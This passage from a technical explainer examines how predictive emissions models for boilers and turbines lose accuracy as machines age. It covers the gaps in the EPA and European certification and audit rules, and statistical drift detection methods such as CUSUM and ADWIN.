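Korpela and colleagues argue for keeping models as simple as possible, and some of their results support this. A linear model's output changes steadily with its inputs, so a small move outside the training data usually causes only a small error, whereas a neural network's output can change sharply there. When the team added the pressure in boiler A's combustion chamber as a third input, the linear model's same-day error rose from 2.65 to 3.01 mg/m³, while the neural network's rose from 2.90 to 38.0. The cause was two brief periods when the pressure was slightly higher than at other times, though still well within its normal range.

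A simple model also makes sensor errors easier to assess. Multiplying a coefficient by the likely error of its sensor gives the effect on the prediction, as in the oxygen example. In a neural network, the effect varies with the operating point. Korpela and colleagues add that plant staff can correct a constant offset in a linear model themselves, using measurements at two points.

This is not a safe general rule, because adaptive boosting narrowly beat the linear models in the 28-month study. Si, Wiens and Du say adaptive boosting is less complex than the two models that did worst, but it is a weighted combination of many models and hardly simple. Their results fit a milder claim, that too much flexibility does harm and that a low training error is a poor reason to choose a model.

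The boilers also suited linear models unusually well, because they burned one fuel in a single burner with a fixed air distribution, and NOx rose almost in a straight line with oxygen over much of the range. A linear formula would fit a gas turbine that switches between burner stages as its load changes much less well, and its error might stay the same for years because it was poor from the start. In the extreme case, a model that always predicts the average has learned no relation that wear could spoil, but it would be too inaccurate to use.

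Korpela and colleagues fitted all the nonlinear models automatically because they wanted a method that plant staff could use without specialist knowledge. They accept that the fuzzy system would probably have done better with manual tuning. Their comparison therefore shows what a small plant without a modelling expert could expect, but not the best that a neural network can do.

The choice of training data can affect how long a model stays accurate, even when its complexity doesn't change. Korpela and colleagues refitted the linear model for boiler B without the records with the most oxygen, where the relation was visibly curved. The new formula still had three coefficients. Its same-day error fell from 2.70 to 2.05 mg/m³, but its error on data from seven months later rose from 3.80 to 4.53. Adding the same-day test records to the original training data also raised the later error, to 4.49.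 Both later errors come from a single run.

Simple models also become wrong when the machine itself changes. In the imaginary turbine, fouling made even the one-line formula wrong. A simple model is still a sensible default where nobody will check it often, mainly because its failures tend to be smaller and easier to correct.

### What a few published units can't show

If the six models in the 28-month study shared one set of sensors, as the comparison suggests, they don't amount to six independent tests. One faulty thermometer could have made all six less accurate. A different model might have performed best on a second machine with a badly worn burner and no sensor fault. Following the first machine for another 28 months would show very little about how machines differ.

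A few successes are also weak evidence of a low failure rate. If half of all emissions models failed within a year, two models picked at random would still both last the year a quarter of the time.

The published records are also not a random sample. Most of the US installations that Si and colleagues mention are not publicly listed, so people outside the companies involved cannot easily find out how many of those models engineers have retrained or abandoned.

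Developers are also more likely to publish a trial that went well than one that went badly. VL Energy & PTAC's *Field Demonstration of Artificial Intelligence powered Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems (PEMS)* (2023), on a project in Alberta, describes the method as "robust, approved, safe, and cost-effective". This may all be true, but the report was written by an industry body and the company that developed the system. Si, Wiens and Du's paper is valuable partly because it reports failures.

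Long records would still be biased even if every company published everything. A continuous record of a model's errors requires an analyser running beside it, and most plants install a model to avoid paying for an analyser. Operators who keep both can notice an error early and retrain the model, as Vanderhaegen and colleagues did every ten days. Where the model has replaced the analyser, its errors can grow unnoticed until someone checks it against a reference instrument at the stack.

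## Official audits of emissions models against stack measurements

In the United States, federal rules set how often an operator must make that check. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued them as Performance Specification 16, which covers testing a predictive emissions monitoring system (PEMS) before and after it enters service. The agency proposed the rules in 2005, received 42 comment letters, and defended its final choices in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). The rules apply to systems installed after 24 April 2009 to show compliance with certain federal emission limits. Plants that trade emission allowances follow separate, stricter rules. Si and Du note that many other countries, such as those in the Gulf, also use the US rules to certify emissions models.

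The full text is in EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023). It requires these checks:

| Check | When | Stack measurements | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a model that only reports excess emissions | Before use | 9 runs | Three loads, 3 runs at each |
| Certification of a model that shows continual compliance | Before use | 27 runs, with tests of bias, variance and correlation | Three loads, 9 runs at each |
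| Sensor check | Daily | None | Any |
| Quarterly audit | Each quarter without a yearly audit | 3 runs | One load is enough |
| Yearly audit | Once a year | 9 runs | Normal load |

### Certification at three loads

In each run, a test crew measures the stack gas by a method EPA prescribes and compares the average with the model's average for the same minutes. A run lasts at least 21 minutes, usually with 7 minutes at each of three points across the stack. The low load is between the lowest safe, stable load and 50 percent of the maximum, the high load is at least 80 percent of the maximum, and the middle load is between the two. If the plant burns several fuels that affect the prediction, the crew must test each one, unless the model's training already covered the differences.

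The engineers must finish training the model before certification starts, so the model is tested on later data than it was trained on. This is a stricter test than many published studies use. But EPA doesn't require a gap between training and testing. A crew could train the model on Monday and certify it on Tuesday, with the same fuel, similar weather and the same amount of dirt on the blades. Even the longer certification needs only about nine and a half hours of measurements. Passing it shows that the model works across the load range of a machine in one condition.

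The crew may also make extra runs and reject up to three at each load in the 27-run test. For the shorter certification, EPA requires a report of all the data, including rejected runs, so a regulator can at least see them. The rule is still generous, as the next example shows.

### The relative accuracy score

EPA scores a model by its relative accuracy, where a lower figure is better:

relative accuracy = (|d| + c) / R × 100%

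c = t × s / √n

Here d is the mean difference between the reference measurements and the model, R is the mean of the reference measurements, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of runs. The confidence term c allows for chance variation. t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs.

Suppose nine runs give a reference mean of 40 ppm. The model reads 37 ppm on average, so the mean difference is 3 ppm, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.4 ppm. Then:

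c = 2.306 × 2.4 / 3 = 1.84 ppm

relative accuracy = (3 + 1.84) / 40 = 12.1%

The limit is 10 percent for concentrations above 100 ppm and 20 percent for those between 10 and 100 ppm. This model therefore passes, although it is 7.5 percent too low on average. If the crew had made twelve runs and the model had been 12 ppm too low in the other three, the score for all twelve would be 20.4 percent, and the model would fail. Rejecting those three runs would bring the score back to 12.1 percent.

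Below 10 ppm, the percentage limit no longer applies, and the mean difference between the model and the stack measurement must be at most 2 ppm. EPA added the looser limits for low emissions after commenters pointed out that errors in the reference measurement matter more there. But many modern turbines emit very little, and for one that emits 5 ppm, a 2 ppm error is 40 percent.

The wording of these limits is flawed because the limit that applies depends on the model's own readings, so a model that reads 95 ppm when the stack emits 105 gets the looser 20 percent limit. EPA admits an error in this passage in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) and supplies a table based on the emissions during the test. The old wording was still in force on 7 August 2026, according to *Appendix B to Part 60* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the rules.

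### Dividing by the emission limit

When emissions during the test average less than half of the legal limit, EPA puts the limit in the denominator instead of the reference mean. If the turbine in the example may emit 100 ppm, its score becomes:

(3 + 1.84) / 100 = 4.8%

The score has fallen by more than half, although the model is no more accurate. A model with the same scatter could be up to 6.2 ppm too low and still pass with 40 ppm in the denominator, or up to 18.2 ppm too low with 100 ppm, predicting about 22 ppm when the stack emits 40.

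This rule is defensible for checking only whether the plant stays within its limit, since 22 and 40 ppm are both well below 100 ppm. It is a poor rule for adding up the plant's emissions over a year or using the model to choose settings. A published relative accuracy therefore means little unless the plant also reports the denominator.

The Turkish turbine discussed earlier shows how far this score can differ from those in research papers. The network that Zheng and Rezazadeh trained on data from 2011 to 2013 had an R-squared of 0.05 in 2015. If its errors that year had a shared offset of 9.6 mg/m³ and a scatter of 5 mg/m³, as their figures suggest, and NOx averaged 65 mg/m³, nine runs would give a relative accuracy of about 21 percent, just over the limit. If the turbine had emitted less than half its legal limit, the score would have been about 10 percent or lower, and the network would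 have passed easily.

### The bias correction

The bias test compares the mean difference with the confidence term. In the example, the mean difference of 3 ppm is larger than the confidence term of 1.84 ppm, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the operator must correct the model. Multiplying every reading by 1 + 3/37, or 1.081, raises the average from 37 to 40 ppm. This recalibration would remove the error completely if wear had lowered all the readings by the same proportion.

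The certification test for bias uses only the runs at the middle load. A model that reads 3 ppm low there and 3 ppm high at full load would get a correction factor that increases its full-load error. The test also appears to correct only models that read low. As worded, it requires a correction only when the difference exceeds the confidence term, which is positive. If the difference is the reference minus the model, it is positive only when the model reads low. A model that overstates emissions would then need no correction, which may not concern regulators but should concern an engineer using the model to run the plant.

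The eCFR is unclear on whether the operator has to repeat the bias test every year. Its table of continuing checks includes bias correction for all models but gives no frequency, while a later paragraph exempts the yearly audit from the statistical tests. An operator who relies on that paragraph could leave the 3 ppm error in place year after year, since the model passes at 12.1 percent.

### Audits after certification

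A quarterly audit consists of at least three 30-minute measurements, and the crew may use a portable analyser instead of the full reference method. The score is the difference between the model's average and the measured average, expressed as a percentage, with no confidence term. If the score included that term, the small number of runs could make a model fail. With three runs, t rises to 4.303, so the confidence term in the example would be 6.0 ppm and the model would fail with a score of 22 percent.

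In the 2023 copy of the rules, a table gave a flat limit of 10 percent for quarterly audits, while the text gave graded limits like those for the yearly audit. The current table refers to the graded limits. The text still sets both a 20 percent limit and a 2 ppm limit for quarterly audits between 10 and 20 ppm. At 15 ppm, the 20 percent limit would allow an error of 3 ppm. Apart from the change to the table, the rules on audits, accuracy and recertification in force in August 2026 are the same as in March 2023, so the recent boom in machine learning has not yet changed them.

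If the model passes every audit in its first year and the yearly audit that follows, the operator can replace the next year's quarterly audits with a single mid-year audit, and can keep doing so until the model fails an audit. Only quarters in which the plant ran for at least 168 hours count, so a backup turbine could go much longer between quarterly audits.

During the consultation, three commenters asked EPA to drop the quarterly audits, one of them arguing that emissions models were "inherently reliable". EPA replied that nobody had presented data to support this, and that a model's performance depends on things that change over time. One commenter wanted no quarterly audits in the second year if the first year went well. EPA kept the mid-year audit to prevent long malfunctions from going unnoticed.

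Others objected that portable analysers were too inaccurate, since an analyser accurate only to within 20 percent can't show that a model is accurate to within 10 percent. EPA cited a test in which portable analysers gave results comparable to those of the reference method, but it covered only two gas-fired plants. The objection has some force, because in the example an analyser that reads 7.5 percent low would agree with a model that is low by the same amount.

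Operators also complained that the 10 percent limit for models was stricter than the 20 percent limit for analysers doing the same job. EPA answered that the analysers' limit dated from the 1970s, and that audit data showed an "overwhelming majority" of installed models could meet 10 percent repeatedly. The data are useful evidence that models can pass more than once, but weaker evidence of how long they stay accurate without attention, because the data came from models still in use, and passing models may have been retuned between audits.

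### The operating envelope and the sensor check

Before certification, the operator must define the model's operating envelope by giving a minimum and maximum for each input, supported by data from the model's development, information from the vendor, or engineering calculations. If the air temperature range is 0 to 35 °C, for example, emissions the model calculates at 37 °C don't count as valid data for showing compliance. The monitoring system must alert the operator when an input leaves its range. If the operator doesn't define the ranges clearly, the model may be used only within the input ranges that occurred during the certification test.

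The rule protects against some input shifts but does little against wear. Fouling gave the imaginary turbine a new combination of power and air temperature, but each value on its own would stay within its range.

Wear can still trigger the rule by accident. As a compressor fouls, the exhaust gets hotter, and on a warm day the exhaust temperature might pass the maximum. The operator then loses valid data but learns that something has changed. If the operator widens the range without taking new stack measurements, the warning stops even though the model's error remains.

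For the daily sensor check, operators may compare duplicate sensors, make spot checks against a known value, or use a second model that predicts each sensor's reading from the others. This second model can also go out of date. Suppose it learned from the imaginary turbine, when it was clean, that the compressor outlet pressure should be 15.0 bar at 15 °C. When fouling lowers the true pressure to 14.4 bar, the second model flags a healthy sensor as faulty. If the system then substitutes 15.0 bar for the measured value, this evidence of fouling never reaches the emissions model. EPA allows such substitute values only with prior approval.

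Replacing a faulty sensor can also make the model less accurate. If the new sensor supplies an important input and gives different readings from the old one, EPA requires a new nine-run audit.

### When ageing requires recertification

Only Section 8.5 of the rules deals with wear directly. It lists "turbine aging", along with process modifications, new operating modes and changes to emission controls, as a change that could significantly alter the emission rate. After any such change, or after a failed quarterly or yearly audit, the operator must certify the model again at three loads.

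The deadline is 60 days of operation or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first, counted from the change or the failed yearly audit. A turbine that runs every day reaches it in about two months, while one that runs one day in four reaches the 180-day limit after only 45 days of operation. The sentence with the deadline doesn't mention failed quarterly audits, so it is unclear how long the operator has after one. The specification also doesn't explain what should happen to the emissions figures the model produced between its last pass and its failure, although a permit or another rule might.

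EPA does not specify when ageing becomes significant or who decides that it has. The specification addresses the owner or operator throughout, so the decision presumably falls to them first, and a regulator could challenge it later. Ageing, unlike a burner modification, does not happen on a known date from which everyone can count 60 days.

The rule depends on a change in the emission rate, which an operator without an analyser also cannot easily tell has happened. The only continuous record of that rate is the model's output, which may not respond to worn fuel nozzles. In practice, the operator will probably learn of the problem from a failed audit, which requires recertification anyway, so the rule's mention of ageing adds very little.

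A permit could make the rule more useful by tying recertification to something the operator can observe, such as running hours since the last overhaul or a given loss of compressor efficiency. Neither reliably shows what has happened in the combustor, but with either one the operator would at least know when to recertify.

### Errors that audits can miss

Three quarterly audits and one yearly audit can involve less than eight hours of measurements in total, or about 0.1 percent of a year of continuous operation. They are good at detecting a large, lasting error at the load the crew tests, but errors that grow between audits are harder to catch.

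Suppose a turbine emits a steady 40 ppm, and wear makes the model's reading fall by 1 ppm a month, a deliberately fast rate. The table gives the audit scores with two denominators, assuming the same scatter as before in the yearly audits. The last column applies if the legal limit is 100 ppm and the operator may use that limit as the denominator in the quarterly audits too, as the definitions in the specification imply.

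| Month | Audit | Error | Score with 40 ppm | Score with 100 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Quarterly | 3 ppm | 7.5% | 3% |
| 6 | Quarterly | 6 ppm | 15% | 6% |
| 9 | Quarterly | 9 ppm | 22.5%, fail | 9% |
| 12 | Yearly | 12 ppm | | 13.8% |
| 18 | Mid-year | 18 ppm | | 18% |
| 24 | Yearly | 24 ppm | | 25.8%, fail |

When the error is divided by 40 ppm, the crew detects the problem after nine months. When it is divided by 100 ppm, the model passes for so long that it qualifies for the lighter audit schedule, and by the time it fails, it reads 16 ppm instead of 40. Each audit shows a larger error than the one before. A regulator who plotted the signed differences over time would see the drift long before the first failed audit, but the rules require only a comparison with the limit.

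The audits can also miss errors that occur only at certain loads. After certification, nobody has to measure the stack at low or high load again unless something triggers recertification. Many turbines switch between burner stages as their load changes, so a worn nozzle might affect emissions at part load while the full-load prediction remains good. If such a turbine normally ran at full load, it would pass its yearly audit even if it spent every night at half load.

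The timing of a compressor wash can affect an audit's result as much as the state of the model does. Suppose fouling makes the model's error grow from 1 ppm just after a wash to 7 ppm just before the next one. An audit in the first week would give a score of 7 percent, and one in the last week would give 22 percent. The specification doesn't tie the audit to the washing schedule, and a plant might well wash the compressor before an audit without intending to cheat. Each audit report should include the date of the last wash. An audit just before a wash would be the harder test, at least for a model of the clean machine, though errors caused by worn nozzles would still show up after a wash.

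When EPA introduced the lighter audit schedule, it explained that the model had to pass its audits "without PEMS training or tuning", but the paragraph of the rules that grants the schedule omits this condition. An operator could apparently retune a model before an audit, pass, and qualify for fewer audits, even though the result would show only that the model was accurate just after tuning.

### Are the statistical tests suitable for learned models?

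In their 28-month study of six NOx models, Si, Wiens and Du argue that regulators need to update their rules to keep pace with machine learning, and that some of the statistical tests are unsuitable for models developed with it. They don't name the unsuitable tests in their abstract. All three tests have problems that are fairly easy to find, though not all of these problems are specific to machine learning.

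The variance test divides the variance of the model's readings at one load by the variance of the reference measurements. With nine runs, the model fails if the ratio is above about 3.4, so a model that varies too little always passes. The test should reject a model whose output fluctuates while the machine runs steadily, as an overfitted network's might. But when the reference measurements hardly vary, EPA lets the operator assume they have a standard deviation of 5 ppm. The model can then pass with a standard deviation of up to about 9 ppm, which is a large variation for a turbine that emits a steady 40 ppm.

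The correlation test combines the runs from all three loads and requires a correlation of at least 0.8. It rejects a model that predicts the same emissions at every load, which the other tests might not. But it can't detect a constant offset, and it can reject a good model of a steady machine. Suppose true emissions vary by only 1 ppm around an average of 20 ppm, and the model's errors are also about 1 ppm and unrelated to the emissions. The correlation is then about 0.71, so the model fails, although its typical error is only 5 percent of the average.

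Commenters raised this problem in 2005, and EPA responded by permanently waiving the test when successive readings are strongly correlated or the signal is weak relative to the noise. The operator can also skip the test if the process can't vary enough. None of the statistical tests apply at loads where emissions are below 10 ppm. These waivers prevent unfair failures, but for a clean, steady turbine, the relative accuracy score may be almost the only check left.

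The test results also depend on the number of records, which may be the best reason to doubt the tests for learned models. EPA designed them for a few dozen runs at a stack, but Si and Du applied them to the 50,512 held-back records of their boiler model. With that many records, the confidence term shrinks to less than 1 percent of the typical error, so even a mean difference of 1 percent of that error would count as bias. The variance ratio would have to stay below about 1.015 instead of 3.4. The relative accuracy score becomes almost the same as the mean difference, which training usually brings close to zero for records from the same period. The same model could therefore fail the bias and variance tests over trivial differences and pass the relative accuracy test without any evidence that it will be accurate next year.

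The formula treats nine runs on one day as independent, but they share the same weather, fuel, sensor errors and dirt. The confidence term therefore describes how much the error varies within that day, not over a year, and more runs on the same day wouldn't change this.

Commenters suggested longer comparisons like those in the emissions-trading rules. EPA rejected this because the cost would make the models uneconomical for ordinary compliance, and it considered test periods like those for analysers sufficient. It also rejected daily checks with calibration gas, since most emissions models have nothing to feed the gas into. These practical arguments are reasonable, but EPA did not address how wear affects the two methods. An analyser still measures the gas when the turbine wears, whereas a model relies on an old relation between emissions and other readings. A short test is therefore weaker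 evidence of a model's accuracy over the next year than of an analyser's, which strengthens the case for later audits.

### The European specification

Europe's equivalent is *Stationary source emissions* (CEN/TS 17198:2018), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It is a technical specification (TS), a provisional document rather than a full European Standard. The committee approved it in March 2018 for an initial three years and published it that August.

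It has remained in place beyond that period without becoming a standard. CEN confirmed it in March 2022, and according to CEN's timetable, a further review closed in September 2025. The Serbian edition carries the code for a confirmed standard, dated 18 September 2025, with the next review in 2028. A Slovak edition of November 2025 reprints the 2018 text unchanged.

The European procedure extends an existing one for analysers, with exceptions for models. It uses numbered quality assurance levels, abbreviated QAL:

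| European step | What it involves | Nearest US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Software certification | Laboratory and field tests of the software | None |
| QAL1 | Documentation of the emissions model and the sensor-checking system | Description of the design and operating envelope |
| QAL2 | Functional test and validation at the plant | Certification at three loads |
| QAL3 | Regular checks during operation | Daily sensor checks and quarterly audits |
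| Annual surveillance test | Test of validity and variability | Yearly audit |

A certificate for the software can't show that a particular model is still accurate, because wear affects the relation that the software learned at one plant. Certifying the software separately is appealing because many plants can buy the same product, but each plant still needs its own checks and the annual test to show that its model is accurate.

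The European document is also narrower. It limits PEMS to plants with well-defined fuels and operating conditions, and excludes those that clean the flue gas after combustion, such as a turbine with a catalyst in its exhaust to remove NOx. The exclusion makes sense for ageing, because a catalyst also wears and the turbine's pressures and temperatures may give no indication of the catalyst's condition.

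Whether a plant may use a model depends on the law and the local authority. Korpela and colleagues wrote in 2017 that EU rules required combustion plants above 100 MW of thermal capacity to measure NOx continuously, and smaller ones to measure it at least every six months. An authority could accept another procedure in place of the six-monthly measurements if the procedure relied on European or other international standards and the authority had verified it.

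More changes are likely in Europe than in the United States. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN 14181 rev* describes a planned revision of the analyser standard that the PEMS procedure depends on, partly to deal with the EU's revised industrial emissions law. The committee was also preparing to ask its members how they use some of its provisional specifications, including whether they apply them in legal emission monitoring and since when (CEN, *Structured procedure and questionnaire*, 2025). Answers about the PEMS specification would help show how much practical experience supports it.

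## Checking a model when fresh measurements are scarce

How soon an operator notices that a model has become inaccurate depends mainly on how often the plant measures what the model predicts. Power stations meter their electricity continuously, so operators can compare a power model's predictions with measurements every few minutes. A plant that has replaced its emissions analyser with a model can make this comparison only when a test crew visits, typically two to four times a year under the US rules. Keeping the analyser would avoid this delay, but analysers drift without daily maintenance, which they don't always get, according to a 2023 comparison of emissions models by Potts and colleagues.

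### Adding up small errors

The simplest alarm goes off when a single residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. It catches large errors quickly but is slow to catch small, lasting ones, because each residual on its own looks like noise. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the residuals up instead. It works as follows:

1. Divide each new residual by the standard deviation the residuals had when the model was accurate.
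2. To watch for a model that predicts too much, reverse the sign, so that overpredictions count as positive.
3. Subtract a fixed allowance and add the result to a running sum.
4. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

A second sum, without the change of sign, detects a model that predicts too little. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explain the allowance and the reset. The allowance steadily lowers the sum, so only an offset larger than the allowance can raise it for long. The reset discards negative sums because they would only mean that recent records look normal, and keeping them would delay the next alarm. The best allowance is half the offset that the operator wants to catch.

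Suppose fouling has lowered the imaginary turbine's output at 15 °C from 100 to 98 MW, while the model still predicts 100. The residuals have a standard deviation of 2 MW, so the offset is one standard deviation. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5.

| Hour | Residual (MW) | Overprediction (standard deviations) | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
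| 3 | −3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | −3.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | −2.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 8 | −3.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 9 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | −3.6 | 1.8 | 5.3, alarm |

No residual here reaches two standard deviations, so the simple alarm would not have gone off. The sum also shows roughly when the change happened and how large it was. It last moved away from zero in hour 2, and the average residual since then is −2.2 MW, close to the true offset of −2 MW.

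### The same test with hourly and quarterly data

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of records before each kind of alarm goes off. The last two columns show its figures for the cumulative sum converted into time.

| Offset (standard deviations) | Records, simple alarm | Records, cumulative sum | Time with hourly data | Time with quarterly audits |
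|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 19 days | 116 years |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 1.6 days | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10 hours | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4 hours | 1 year |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 hours | 8 months |

An offset of one standard deviation therefore takes about ten hours to detect with hourly data and more than two and a half years with quarterly audits. If the plant has qualified for two audits a year, detection takes five years, and the turbine may well have had an overhaul by then.

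These settings make little sense for audits, which don't need a false alarm rate as low as one a century. By a standard approximation, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would shorten the average delay to about six audits, or a year and a half, with a false alarm roughly every 15 years. That seems much better, because a false alarm leads only to an extra stack test.

An audit also averages several runs, which reduces the noise. If the errors of three runs were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be 1.7 times smaller than that of a single run. An offset of one single-run standard deviation would then equal 1.7 standard deviations of the audit average, and the original test would detect it after about five audits. The real gain is smaller because the errors of runs on the same day aren't independent.

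The figures in the table assume that the operator knows the average and standard deviation of the model's normal errors. Dozens of residuals are enough for a fair estimate of both, but collecting them at four a year would take a decade. An operator with so few measurements may do better to plot the signed residuals and inspect them by eye.

The textbook chapter describes starting the sum at half the threshold instead of zero after a repair. The test then detects an offset of one standard deviation after 6.4 records instead of 10.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, one in 430 records instead of one in 465. This would suit an operator who has just corrected a model and isn't sure the correction worked.

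### Comparing older and newer records

The cumulative sum needs a chosen offset and a known starting point. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), a method by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) that Tveten and Stakkeland call popular, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent residuals and changes the window's length as follows:

1. Add the newest residual to the window.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, at many different places.
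3. For each cut, compare the averages of the two parts.
4. If the averages differ by more than chance would allow, report a change and drop records from the old end of the window.
5. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows while nothing changes.

In the basic version, the permitted difference is

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The formula applies to values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the imaginary turbine's residuals always lie between −10 and 10 MW, and δ is 0.05. The averages must then differ by 4.6 MW before the method detects a change with 200 records in each part, or by 1.6 MW with 2,000 in each.

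This caution makes the basic version slow. With 4,000 old records in the window, it would need about 760 new ones, or a month of hourly data, to detect the 2 MW offset that the cumulative sum detected in ten hours. A version that uses the observed scatter of the residuals is quicker. The method detects only changes, so if a model's predictions have been 2 MW too high since its first day in service, the averages will match and no alarm will go off.

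### False alarms from correlated residuals

The figures so far assume that each residual is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of hourly plant data. If a damp humidity sensor makes the power model read 1.2 standard deviations too high for one afternoon, the running sum rises by 0.7 an hour. It passes 5 in the eighth hour, although the turbine and the model haven't changed, because the test counts the same disturbance again each hour.

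Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain that successive residuals are correlated whenever a plant takes readings faster than a disturbance dies away. More frequent readings then add less new information than their number suggests. If each residual retains 90 percent of the previous one, the sum of a long series has 4.4 times the standard deviation of a sum of independent residuals. A threshold designed to give one false alarm in 465 records will then give many more. Alarms based on several quantities together have the same weakness. In simulations, *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) found that a test designed to give one false alarm in 370 records gave them much more often when the data were correlated.

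One remedy is to raise the threshold, but this delays real alarms. Another is to predict each residual from the previous ones and test only the prediction error. This makes the tested values independent again, but it also removes most of a lasting offset. If each residual retains 90 percent of the previous one, a new 3 MW offset appears in full in the first hour. From the second hour, the prediction includes 90 percent of the offset, leaving only 0.3 MW to detect.

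In *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, Chin and Apley (2008) simulated how correlation between successive records slows detection, using tests that gave one false alarm in 500 records. They added an offset of 1.5 times the standard deviation of the data's unpredictable part. The best weighted-average test detected it after an average of 5.5 records when the data were independent, and 130 when each value retained 90 percent of the previous one. The method is also sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. For a test tuned to small offsets, an estimate of 0.89 when the true correlation is 0.90 raises the variance of the tested average by about 20 percent, which brings back some of the false alarms.

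Larsen and colleagues' method tests every possible date of change within a recent window. It detected offsets about as fast as a well-tuned cumulative sum but was more likely to find the right date. An accurate date is useful at a plant because an engineer can compare it with the maintenance log.

Slow wear can be checked more easily by testing one average per day, taken at steady full load. Ten records then take ten days to collect, which is quick enough for fouling that builds up over months. The daily averages will still be somewhat correlated, since humid weather can last a week, so the threshold should come from a trial on the plant's own records rather than a textbook table.

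### Motors on fifteen ships

Tveten and Stakkeland set their thresholds this way in their study of ship propulsion motors. For each motor, they trained a gradient-boosting model to predict the winding temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling temperatures. They then ran the detector on records they had kept out of training and chose the threshold that gave five false alarms across all 45 motors. The whole data set contains 162 motor-years of readings, averaged by the minute.

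Maintenance on the cooling had shifted the temperatures on several ships. Tveten and Stakkeland estimated the offset in the residuals and subtracted it instead of retraining the models, so only one number per sensor had to change. They compared two ways of doing this.

The first method is a form of cumulative sum. For each possible date of change, it multiplies the average residual since that date by the square root of the number of records. An average of 7 degrees over 100 minutes scores 70, and so does an average of 1 degree over 4,900 minutes. If the scores of the motor's sensors add up to more than a threshold, the method collects more records and then subtracts their average residual from later residuals. The second method continuously subtracts a weighted moving average of past residuals.

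Either correction could hide the fault the system is meant to detect, because an overheating motor also produces an offset. Both methods therefore exclude the most recent residuals, over a period longer than any overheating is likely to last.

Tveten and Stakkeland modelled their 1,000 simulated faults on one real event, because real overheating was too rare to test on. Each fault raised the temperature at one sensor by 0.62 °C a minute until it reached 145 °C, the assumed point of failure. All the real shifts were downward, so the upward ones in the table are reversals of these. They used a fixed alarm at 130 °C for comparison.

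| Temperature shifts | Method | False alarms | Missed faults | Median minutes to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, downward | No correction | 4 | 68 | 82 |
| | Cumulative sum | 9 | 30 | 73 |
| | Moving average | 4 | 30 | 73 |
| | Fixed 130 °C alarm | 0 | 0 | 115 |
| Reversed, upward | No correction | 189 | 58 | 65 |
| | Cumulative sum | 10 | 95 | 72 |
| | Moving average | 4 | 95 | 72 |
| | Fixed 130 °C alarm | 1 | 0 | 98 |
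| Removed | No correction | 13 | 66 | 73 |
| | Cumulative sum | 9 | 61 | 73 |
| | Moving average | 4 | 57 | 73 |
| | Fixed 130 °C alarm | 0 | 0 | 106 |

With the real shifts, correction more than halved missed faults and led to detection nine minutes earlier. It did not reduce false alarms, because a model that predicts temperatures that are too high rarely gives any. The case for correction is stronger when the shifts go upward. The test records cover about 67 motor-years, so 189 false alarms work out to about one per motor every four months, and a crew would soon learn to ignore them.

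After upward shifts, the uncorrected detector missed fewer faults than the corrected ones, but only because its residuals were already close to the alarm level. The corrected detectors missed more faults on hotter motors than on cooler ones, probably because a hotter motor has less time before it fails. A motor heating at 0.62 °C a minute takes 11 minutes longer to reach 145 °C if it starts 7 °C cooler.

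The fixed alarm missed no faults but typically gave only 15 minutes' warning before failure, while the corrected detectors gave 42 to 56 minutes. Tveten and Stakkeland acknowledge that setting the fixed alarm as low as 130 °C required detailed knowledge of the motors' past. They suggest using both kinds of alarm. This seems right, since the corrected detectors missed 30 to 95 faults in 1,000, which is a lot for a ship that depends on its motors.

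The simpler moving average did at least as well as the cumulative sum in every row. This may not hold for other machines, because the study covers only sudden shifts in the average. Both methods need a new temperature reading every minute, so neither would help with an emissions model that gets only a few measurements a year.

### Signs that need no measurement

When there is no fresh measurement, an operator can still check whether current operating conditions resemble those in the model's training data. The input-range check in the US emissions rules does this crudely, but it can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each normal on their own.

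A distance measure can. The usual one is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the inputs normally vary together. For air temperature T and compressor outlet pressure p, it comes to

D² = [(T − average T) / s₁]² + [(p − the p expected at T) / s₂]²

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the temperature and s₂ is the scatter of the pressure around its expected value. Suppose the clean imaginary turbine ran between 5 and 25 °C during training, with an average of 15 °C, an s₁ of 5 °C and an s₂ of 0.1 bar. On a 25 °C day, the clean machine has its expected pressure of 14.1 bar, so D is 2. The fouled machine at 15 °C has a pressure of 14.4 bar instead of 15.0. Both of its readings are inside their training ranges, but D is 6.

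Another sign is disagreement within an ensemble. Engineers train several models on the same records, usually starting from different random numbers, and compare their predictions. The predictions match where the records determine the answer and tend to diverge elsewhere. For example, the three formulas discussed earlier give the same output for the clean turbine but 100, 96 and 104 MW for the fouled one, a standard deviation of 3.3 MW.

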